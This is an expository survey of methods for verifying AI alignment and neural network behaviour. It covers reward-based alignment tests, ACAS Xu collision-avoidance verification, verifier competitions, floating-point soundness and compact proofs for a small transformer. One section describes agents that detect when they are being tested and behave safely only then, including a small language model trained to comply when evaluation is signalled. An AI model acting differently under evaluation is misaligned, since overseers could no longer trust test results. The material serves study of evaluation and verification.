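- *Values*, meaning the total the robot expects from a state or from an action. At most k(d + 1) queries are needed, where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The tester works out each reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next.
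- *Preferences between paths.* Each answer gives one inequality. If the tester uses randomly generated paths, the number of questions needed to approximate the polytope accurately grows only logarithmically.

On the small island, k = 3 and d = 1, so these come to one query for the weights, three for rewards and six for values. Two well-chosen preference questions are enough because the tester needs only a verdict and doesn't have to recover the weights. Learning the robot's reward function would take more questions, and they would have to be adapted to each robot.

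Preferences can also give too little information. Skalse and colleagues show that even error-free comparisons between individual paths give only the order of those paths, which may not be enough when actions have uncertain results. For example, if a robot prefers A to B and B to C, the tester still doesn't know whether it would give up a guaranteed B for an even chance of A or C.

When the tester can only watch the robot act, certainty is impossible. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that chooses its actions at random. If half of the actions in some state are acceptable, the robot has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of answering 20 questions about that state correctly. More questions reduce that chance but never to zero. The proof doesn't apply if the tester can read the probability of each action, since in a finite environment the tester could then check every state.

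The researchers therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to ask for an action. They compared these with the exact tests on grids of various sizes, using robots with randomly chosen reward functions. The tests that used weights or path preferences made no errors. Asking about every state along a few informative paths was almost as accurate, but occasionally passed a misaligned robot. Asking only about the states behind the essential inequalities took fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Asking about every state in which the choice of action matters a lot was wasteful, because the number of questions grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complicated.

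### A feature the test never touches

Suppose the human also assigns −100 to stepping on a bird's nest. The small island has no nests, so every path across it has a nest count of zero, and the difference in nest count between any two paths is also zero. The nest weight is therefore multiplied by zero in all 15 inequalities.

A robot that weights green at 50, white at −1, blue at −50 and nests at +1,000 passes the test. This result is correct for the small island, where the robot does exactly what the human wants, but on another island it would go out of its way to trample nests.

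Asking for the weights directly doesn't solve this by itself. The tester would see the weight of 1,000, but it would have no effect on the inequalities. The method that samples rewards would not recover that weight, because the proof removes any feature that adds no information in the test environment. Removing such a feature cannot change the verdict for that environment. An engineer could list the features whose column in the table of inequalities contains only zeros, and report that the test does not cover them. This works only for features that somebody has thought to include.

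*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a similar case called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target and stay off the grass, and checks it in a world without lava. The function has no penalty for lava, so in a new world with lava, a robot that follows the function literally drives straight through the lava.

They have the robot treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the world where she tested it. Reward functions that would have produced similar behaviour there remain about equally plausible, including some that penalise lava heavily. A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty goes around the lava. It treats the untested weight on lava as unknown, whereas a reward function can pass Brown and colleagues' test with any value for that weight.

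They suggest extending their test to several environments by requiring the robot to satisfy the inequalities for all of them. This would catch the nest problem if at least one environment had nests that affected the best route.

The test result may not carry over to a new environment, even one with all the same features, if actions have different effects there. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability during the test. A robot that assigns 0 to both states and a robot that assigns +10 to X and −10 to Y will value that action equally. If the action always leads to X after deployment, the first robot will value it at 0 and the second at +10. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: when the effects of actions differ between the two environments, evidence that reveals only such averages does not constrain the expected rewards in the new environment. Their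 result relies on rewards that can vary with the next state, which Brown and colleagues' main setting does not allow.

### The driving experiment

People usually can't write down their reward function for driving, so Brown and colleagues also built a test from people's choices. A person sees two paths that a simulated car could take near another car and picks the better one. A program selects the pairs for which the person's choice should reveal the most about their values, and those pairs then become test questions for robots.

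This version tests for approximate alignment. The researchers estimate how much better the preferred path is in each pair and discard pairs where the difference is less than ε, because a slightly misaligned robot could reasonably answer those differently. They then remove duplicates and any question whose answer follows from the others.

The first experiments used a synthetic human, a program that answers according to a hidden reward function. Each test drew on 10, 25, 50 or 100 of its answers, and each experiment ran ten times. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Using more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

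The researchers counted a candidate as truly aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward function on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The 100% accuracy therefore shows that a candidate's answers to a few questions can predict its answers to many similar ones, but it doesn't show how the cars would drive.

The pilot study with real people, who were the researchers themselves, reached 72% accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%, because they had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned candidates. The 72% is the highest result across the values of ε they tried. To decide which candidates were truly aligned, they looked at one optimal path for each and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into. The pilot is weak evidence that the method works with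 human preferences, and it gives little indication of how well it works.

Many questions also compare two bad paths, and an aligned robot that never takes either path can still rank them differently from the human. When the researchers generated extra questions at random and answered them using their estimate of the human's reward function, the test became so strict that almost nothing passed.

Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also do without a written reward function. Their robot learns from a person's demonstrations and calculates a bound on its own regret that should hold with high confidence. It uses this bound to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The bound is probabilistic and depends on the robot's model of how people demonstrate.

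### Two environments that cover all the others

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment that shares the same states and human reward function. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it.

The tester first rescales each reward function so that its worst state scores 0 and its best scores 1. With the island's rewards, blue becomes 0, green becomes 1 and white becomes (−1 + 50) / 100 = 0.49. The tester then builds two artificial environments in which the robot can either stay where it is forever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or worst state.

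Suppose the tester wants to know the robot's score for white to within 0.01. In one environment, the gamble has a 48% chance of leading to green, so the robot should stay on white. In the other, the chance is 50%, so it should gamble. A robot that does both must score white between 0.48 and 0.50. The tester sets similar odds for every other state, and the robot must stay everywhere in the first environment and gamble everywhere in the second.

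The robot that enjoyed walking passed the test on the small island but fails this one. Its score for white is 0.51, so it turns down the 50% gamble. It should fail, because the theorem also covers environments with other discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever would be worth 100 to that robot, so it would never go to the goal.

The last step of the proof shows that close scores imply low regret. If the two rescaled reward functions never differ by more than δ, their totals for any policy differ by at most δ / (1 − γ). The robot might overrate its own policy and underrate the human's best policy by that amount each, so it loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ). To keep regret below ε, the tester sets δ = ε(1 − γ) / 2. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the regret is at most 0.2 on the rescaled rewards. Since δ depends on γ, a test built for one discount factor covers lower ones but not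 higher ones.

"Two queries" also understates the amount of testing, because each query returns the robot's action in every state. A system with a million states would give two million answers. The tester would also need a world in which any state can lead to the best or worst possible one at exact odds. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't apply to a robot that values all states equally. Such a robot is indifferent to every gamble, so it could give all the right answers by chance and still act in any way afterward.

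### When the assumptions fail

The test relies on the robot being rational, sharing the human's features and answering truthfully.

*Rationality* lets the tester predict behaviour from weights. A robot with the human's exact weights but a poor planner would pass the test and might still walk into the water. Its value module would be correct, but the integration would have failed. Discarding close questions allows for small departures from rationality, but the exact guarantee requires full rationality.

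Inferring rewards from behaviour can be more fragile than inferring behaviour from rewards. Hong and colleagues show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, carefully chosen biases in a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. They also identify conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. This matters for any test whose answer key comes from human choices.

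Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that features can be complicated and can be learned by a neural network, so a weighted sum is less restrictive than it sounds. They also cite robots that detect when their features cannot explain a person's input and ask about what is missing. Finally, they argue that an approximate match may be good enough. None of this helps with a feature that affects the robot's choices only outside the test environment, since the test gives neither side any sign that the feature exists.

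*Truthful answers* matter most when the tester asks for preferences. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents that can detect signs of being tested. If two agents behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere, no test based on behaviour alone can tell them apart. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid where a bridge crosses lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts after deployment. An agent that avoids lava only when it sees guardrails gets a perfect test score, then takes a short cut through the lava when they are missing.

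He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever its input openly signalled an evaluation. It complied perfectly when the signal was open and less reliably when it was only implied. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that models tend to develop this behaviour on their own.

Santos-Grueiro proves that an agent's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment only to the extent that its inputs distinguish the two. Disguising the test would therefore help. But a request to choose between two drawn paths is hard to mistake for ordinary driving, so a robot could easily learn to treat it differently. If the robot has a separate value module, an engineer can read the weights from it instead of asking questions. She would then have to check that the robot uses those weights when it acts.

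## Neural networks that replaced an aircraft collision-avoidance table

Brown and colleagues' tester can read a robot's values from a short list of weights, one for each feature. An engineer can also read every parameter of a neural network, but each one means little by itself, so she has to prove what they compute together. One of the most popular test cases for such proofs is a set of 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

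These networks are a close precedent for a small learned value module. They score five manoeuvres, and the aircraft carries out the best-scoring one. Unlike most learned modules, they have a specification, because engineers trained them to reproduce a table of scores computed from an explicit objective.

### The table

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table. It gives a score to each of five "advisories" in each situation. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Seven variables describe the situation:

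- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The objective of the ACAS Xu table is to avoid collisions with as few disruptive alerts as possible. The designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process and calculated the scores by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later situations to earlier ones. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the best score available in the next situation, averaged over the situations that might come next. Each score therefore combines the objective with a forecast of how the aircraft will move, and a bad forecast would produce bad scores even if the objective were right. The consequence engine's severity scores involve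 no forecast, because a separate simulator makes the predictions.

The table covers 120 million situations and holds 600 million scores. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180. That is too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues put the practical limit at about 120 megabytes.

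### Fitting the table into networks

Julian and colleagues' first solution was a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which takes up 2.4 megabytes. Such networks usually learn by minimising their average squared error, but even a small error can change which advisory scores best. If the table scores two advisories at −1.0 and −1.1, an error of 0.2 in one of them can reverse their order. A network trained this way reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

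The table gives a right answer for every situation on its grid, so the researchers could test the network on all 120 million situations. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of them, or about 2.4 million. Yet the network did better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come dangerously close without hitting each other, was 1.55 per 10,000 encounters using the table and 1.27 using the network.

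The likely reason is that real encounters fall between the grid points. The table uses the nearest entry, whereas the network's output changes smoothly from one point to the next. The table only approximated what the objective requires, so a difference from it could be an improvement.

The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller ones. Each handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the loss of vertical separation. At first, the smaller networks led to about 25% more near mid-air collisions than an updated version of the table did.

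One difficulty was the penalty for ending an alert too early. It applies when the previous advisory was a turn and flying straight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other. At the edge of this region, the score for "clear of conflict" can drop abruptly from about 0 to −15 or lower. A network's output is continuous, so it reproduces this drop badly. The researchers trained the networks without the penalty, then used a formula to apply it to the networks' outputs. They also adapted the training to "online costs", further adjustments the system makes to the scores during flight.

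After these changes, the networks performed about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters, with 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 compared with the table's 1.47. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. But the aircraft now acts on scores that depend on the networks, the penalty and the online costs, and a proof about the networks does not cover the other two.

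### How a solver checks a network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the 45 networks. In the version they checked, each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 units in total. The *lowest* score marks the best advisory. The system uses the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation to choose which network to run, so these two are not inputs.

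Each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The unit is on when z is positive, which means it outputs z unchanged, and off when z is negative, which means it outputs 0.

Once a solver fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any permitted input breaks the property. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of on and off, so a solver has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

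A network with two units shows how. Katz and colleagues use it as an illustration. It has one input, x, and computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Simple bounds are too loose, because each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and their sum could therefore be as high as 2. The solver splits the problem on the first unit:

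- *First unit on.* Then x is between 0 and 1. The second unit receives −x, which cannot be positive, so its output is 0. This leaves y = x, which is at most 1.
- *First unit off.* Then x is between −1 and 0. The second unit receives −x, which cannot be negative, so it passes −x along. This leaves y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Two units have four on-off combinations, but the solver needed only two cases to complete the proof, because once the first unit's state was fixed, the bounds determined the second's.

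Katz and colleagues write that this network's output is always identical to its input, but an input of −1 gives an output of 1. According to their equations, the network computes the absolute value of x. The error doesn't affect their example, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1. But if experts can misdescribe a network with two units, an informal description of one with 300 is not reliable.

Their solver, Reluplex, postpones splitting. It starts with trial values that may break some units' rules, repairs those units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After each split it tightens the bounds on the other units, and the researchers often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. One property took an average of 1,240 splits per network.

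They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

### Why no solver is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. This means that finding a counterexample can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check, even though checking a proposed one only requires running the network on it.

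The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the puzzle asks for values of a, b, c and other statements that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can test this condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra units rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A solver that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

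This result concerns the worst case, so proofs for particular networks may still be fast. The problem is also decidable, because a complete solver always finishes eventually.

### What the ten properties cover

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. Six of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
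| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
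| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The network disagreed with the table on the counterexample to property 8, which revealed a gap in the implementation. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2 failed for a different reason. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The solver could detect that this violated the property, but people had to decide whether the property or the networks were wrong. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, which means the error was in the property.

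Even the properties that Reluplex proved guarantee less than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft are flying fast toward each other. Even at the lowest speeds it covers, they close at about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by less than 25 feet in that time, so if the two are at the same height, the advisory comes far too late. A turn in either direction would also satisfy Property 3, because the property excludes only "clear of conflict".

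Property 5 applies when two aircraft are 250 to 400 feet apart with no vertical separation left. Every situation it covers is already a near mid-air collision, which, without vertical separation, means coming within 500 feet.

These are sensible checks of whether the networks learned the table's general pattern, but they do not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. Katz and colleagues identify that as a question for future work.

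### Collisions once the aircraft moves

A proof about one advisory cannot establish whether the system is safe, because it issues a new advisory every second and each turn changes the situation for the next one. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore combined the networks with equations for the motion of both aircraft.

They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would also have to cope with noise, delays and intruders that turn, but it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

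Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. They divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small cells according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory and whether the aircraft are converging vertically. Their first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep only the states where the networks would really have issued that advisory.
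4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states are left or until they reach a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every cell, a system that rounds its inputs in this way is safe. If the search reaches a starting point, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay ends safely, they make the grid finer and search again.

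They had hoped to prove the system safe. Instead, the search usually found a near mid-air collision with the original networks in less than a minute. The examples have different causes:

- A fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way.
- An intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path. The networks turn the aircraft back into the path and cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened.
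- A few seconds before another collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the number that represents its direction jumps from −π to π. Two nearly identical situations therefore have inputs at opposite ends of the network's range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

The researchers did prove safety under narrower conditions. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs has no near mid-air collisions. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cells. The proof no longer holds at slightly lower speeds, and they found a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

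Random simulation is much worse than the backward search at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the two aircraft at the same height, and each batch contained about 17 near mid-air collisions on average. In all 150 million encounters, none of these collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, the average fell to 0.07 near mid-air collisions per batch. Katz and colleagues write that earlier certification methods included "exhaustively testing" the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a sample of that size would usually contain no near mid-air collisions between aircraft converging from different heights.

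It is harder to say which part of the design is at fault. Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the table, so it is unclear whether the networks copied the table badly or the table already contained the bad advice. The first example might come from the table, which has the same limited range. The jump in direction looks more like a fault in how the designers presented the situation to the networks. The objective may also contribute, since it balances collisions against unnecessary alerts rather than forbidding collisions outright.

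The successful proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran point out that the original networks could still be unsafe under the same conditions, because they may respond differently between grid points. An engineer could remove this difference by building the rounding step into the aircraft. The networks would then behave like a large table again, but take up only a few megabytes. The method would work for any size or type of network, because it only runs the network and doesn't analyse its units. Like exhaustive testing, it is manageable for the five continuous inputs here but would be infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels.

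### What current verifiers attempt

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13.

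The tool α,β-CROWN won both times. It runs branch and bound, the strategy used in the two-unit example, on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Three of the 2026 benchmarks show how the questions change as the networks grow:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | What the verifier has to decide |
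|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ACAS Xu networks | About 13,000 each | 186 | Whether the ten properties hold |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | Whether a tiny change to a chosen image can change its label |
| One image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | Whether changing one or more pixels of a chosen image can change its label |

The time limits for the 186 ACAS Xu questions add up to six hours, or just under two minutes per question. Reluplex took an average of about eleven minutes per network for property 3 and more than two and a half hours for property 1.

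Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and the proposers simplified them further by replacing one standard component. In each question, every colour value in an image can change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The proposers removed images that a basic verifier could handle easily and images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. Some researchers instead prove properties of small transformers by using their internal structure.

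VGGNet16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it are much narrower, because each concerns only small changes to a particular image. A proof shows that the label stays the same under those changes, but not that the label is right or that the network behaves well on any other image. The vision transformers, for example, label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A similar proof about a value module would show that small changes to one chosen example cannot alter its ranking, but the ranking could still be wrong.

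Properties that compare two inputs would often be more useful for a value module. An engineer might want to prove, for example, that making an outcome more harmful never improves its score. A related property is that small changes never have a large effect, for any input. Katz and colleagues could prove this only for small networks, because their solver had to analyse two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units. The competition's older format for writing properties could not express such comparisons. A version released in 2026 lets a property refer to several networks or to several runs of the same one.

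The competition also shows how people decide whether to trust a verifier. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample that works. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, no tool loses points.

The tools vary in how much they guarantee. SobolBox, which came twelfth, sometimes reports that a property holds because sampling and searching found no violations, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Bak and Doug Wehbe used an AI coding assistant to write most of the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months. Its answers may still be correct, but a good score is weaker evidence of soundness than a proof that the verifier is correct.

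### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store a network's numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format that keeps only 24 significant binary digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives a simple example of the difference:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24

The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1. But 2^24 + 1 is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2^24 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets the right answer. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which can vary between chips and even between runs on the same chip.

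An error of this kind can change a decision. Suppose the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and one advisory's score is the sum above while another's is 0.5. The sum is 1 in exact arithmetic, so the system chooses the second advisory, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0, so it chooses the first. A proof that the system always chooses the second advisory would be correct for the mathematical network but false for the one on the aircraft. People can also deliberately build networks that behave differently once deployed.

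Verifiers also have rounding problems. Exact arithmetic is slow, so Reluplex uses floating-point numbers. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic in the verifier could guarantee soundness, but only for the mathematical network, not for the network as it runs on a computer.

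VNN-COMP faced the same issue when judging counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the property's exact conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove that a property holds while another produced a "counterexample" that violated only the relaxed version.

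In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. A counterexample's input must now meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. There are then three possibilities:

- If the output clearly breaks the property, with no tolerance, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the organisers do not penalise the tool that submitted it, but they do not use the result against other tools either.
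- If the output misses by more than that, the answer is wrong.

For example, suppose the property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. A tool submits an input for which the official run scores "clear of conflict" 0.00005 above the lowest score. The gap is too small to dismiss the submission as a mistake by the tool, but the input does not disprove the property.

The new rule makes the judging repeatable. Ladner and colleagues concede that it doesn't settle which answer is right in such borderline cases, since the official run is itself a rounded calculation and other software might give a different result.

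One remedy is to build the network with fixed-point arithmetic, in which the computer stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of the additions no longer matters, and 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is always 1. Multiplication still requires rounding, because a thousandth times a thousandth is a millionth, but the designer can specify where the rounding happens and how large the error can be. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions this approach as a way to make verification sound for deployed networks.

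An engineer would have to verify the integer version itself, because converting a network's parameters to integers changes its scores slightly. She would also have to prove that no sum becomes too large to store. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and on many processors adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648, which would turn the worst possible score into the best.

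## Proving what a small transformer computes

Solvers such as Reluplex work through a network's equations without using knowledge of how the network performs its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge makes a proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its parameters.

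The chosen task has a complete and undisputed specification. The network receives a list of k whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. If researchers could prove little about a network trained on even this task, the prospects for verifying a learned value module would be poor.

The network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. For lists of four numbers, it has 8,320 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points.

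### What counts as a proof

Each theorem has the form "this model's accuracy is at least b", where accuracy is the share of all possible lists that the model gets right. The proof has two parts:

- a program that reads the model's parameters and returns the number b
- a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, the program never returns more than the true accuracy

The complete proof consists of the argument and a record of running the program on one particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

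A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless proof. At the other extreme, brute force tests the model on every possible input. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and testing them all takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. This gives each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. The average model therefore gets roughly 13,000 lists wrong, so there is an implementation gap even on this task.

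For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would require about 2^148 operations. The researchers estimate that this is 2^70 times the computing used to train GPT-3.

### How the model finds the largest number

The model's calculation has three parts. The attention circuit determines how much weight each number in the list receives. The output circuit determines how a number with a given weight changes the 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The direct path adds the effect of the last number in the list, bypassing attention. The model's answer is the number with the highest score.

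Gross and colleagues found that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. When a number gets all the attention, it raises its own score about 21.7 points more than it raises the other numbers' scores.

With these averages and the list 7, 9, 10, 3, the 10 gets 76% of the attention, the 9 gets 22% and the 7 gets 2%. The score for 10 is then about 16.5 and the score for 9 about 4.8. The direct path typically contributes only about 2.5 points, too little to change the answer.

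The list 9, 9, 10, 9 is much closer. The 10 gets 53% of the attention and the three 9s share 47%, so 10 leads by only 1.5 points and the direct path could reverse the order. A description such as "it attends to the largest number and copies it" is accurate for both lists, but it doesn't show whether the model gets the second one right, which a proof must do.

### Checking combinations instead of lists

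The longer of the two main kinds of shortened proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Pick a wrong answer. Let wᵢ be the weight of the i-th number before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Let cᵢ be the number of points by which that number, given full attention, favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let d be the same quantity for the direct path. The wrong answer wins if

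(Σ wᵢcᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ) + d > 0

The weights are positive, so this is the same as Σ wᵢ(cᵢ + d) > 0, a sum in which each number in the list contributes one term.

In the list 20, 35, 50, 41, the maximum (50) and the last number (41) fix two of the terms. The terms for 20 and 35 don't depend on each other, so their sum is at most twice the larger one. If the model gives the right answer for both 20, 20, 50, 41 and 35, 35, 50, 41, it must also give the right answer for the original list. A number's position also has a small effect, and the proof assumes the worst order.

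The program therefore needs to check only combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number. There are 87,360 of these, each with a few variants depending on how often the other number occurs. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is how many different numbers can appear in a list. The proof takes about 34 million operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31%.

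The same strategy works on longer lists. The researchers trained another 604 models, some on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%, while the true accuracy, estimated from sampling, is about 99.5%. Exhaustive testing could not establish even the lower figure, because there are more than 10^36 such lists.

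### Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including brute force and the cubic proof. The other 100 avoid going through every combination of three numbers by grouping cases and assuming the worst about each group. For example, a program can treat all numbers well below the maximum alike by assuming that each has the most harmful effect that any of them has on the output scores.

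Adding the separate worst cases of two quantities can give a bound far below the true minimum of their sum. Suppose a total is f + g, and both depend on a setting y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is between −1 and 1. When y = 1, f is 10 and g is between −11 and −9. The total is never below −1, but adding the lowest f, 0, to the lowest g, −11, gives a bound of −11. The researchers address this with what they call the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average of g for each y into f. The new f is always 0 and what remains of g is between −1 and 1, so the bound improves to −1.

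These are some of the results for lists of four numbers, averaged over the 151 models:

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic, with the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
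| Simplified further, to avoid more matrix products | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last two strategies should scale better to large vocabularies and models, but with only 64 numbers they save almost nothing and give up a lot of accuracy.

Even the 95.31% guarantee is weak as a safety claim. It allows the model to be wrong about roughly 790,000 lists, about 60 times as many as it actually gets wrong. It is also an average that counts every list equally, so a value module with the same guarantee could make all its errors on the decisions that matter most. The proofs about ACAS Xu cover narrower sets of situations, but they rule out every violation within those sets. An engineer could get some of that assurance from the cubic proof by recording which combinations it failed to certify and designing the system not to rely on the module for them.

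### Why small errors add up

Gross and colleagues write the attention circuit as a 64-by-64 table that gives the attention score for each pairing of the last number with another number. In the table's main component, the score rises steadily with the size of the other number. This component is about 600 times as strong as the next, so a program can replace the table with it and bound the small remainder.

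It is hard to bound the remainder with little computation. The table is the product of four matrices, and the purpose of a shorter proof is to avoid multiplying them out. If the program simplifies each matrix separately, each simplification introduces a small error, and the bound has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine.

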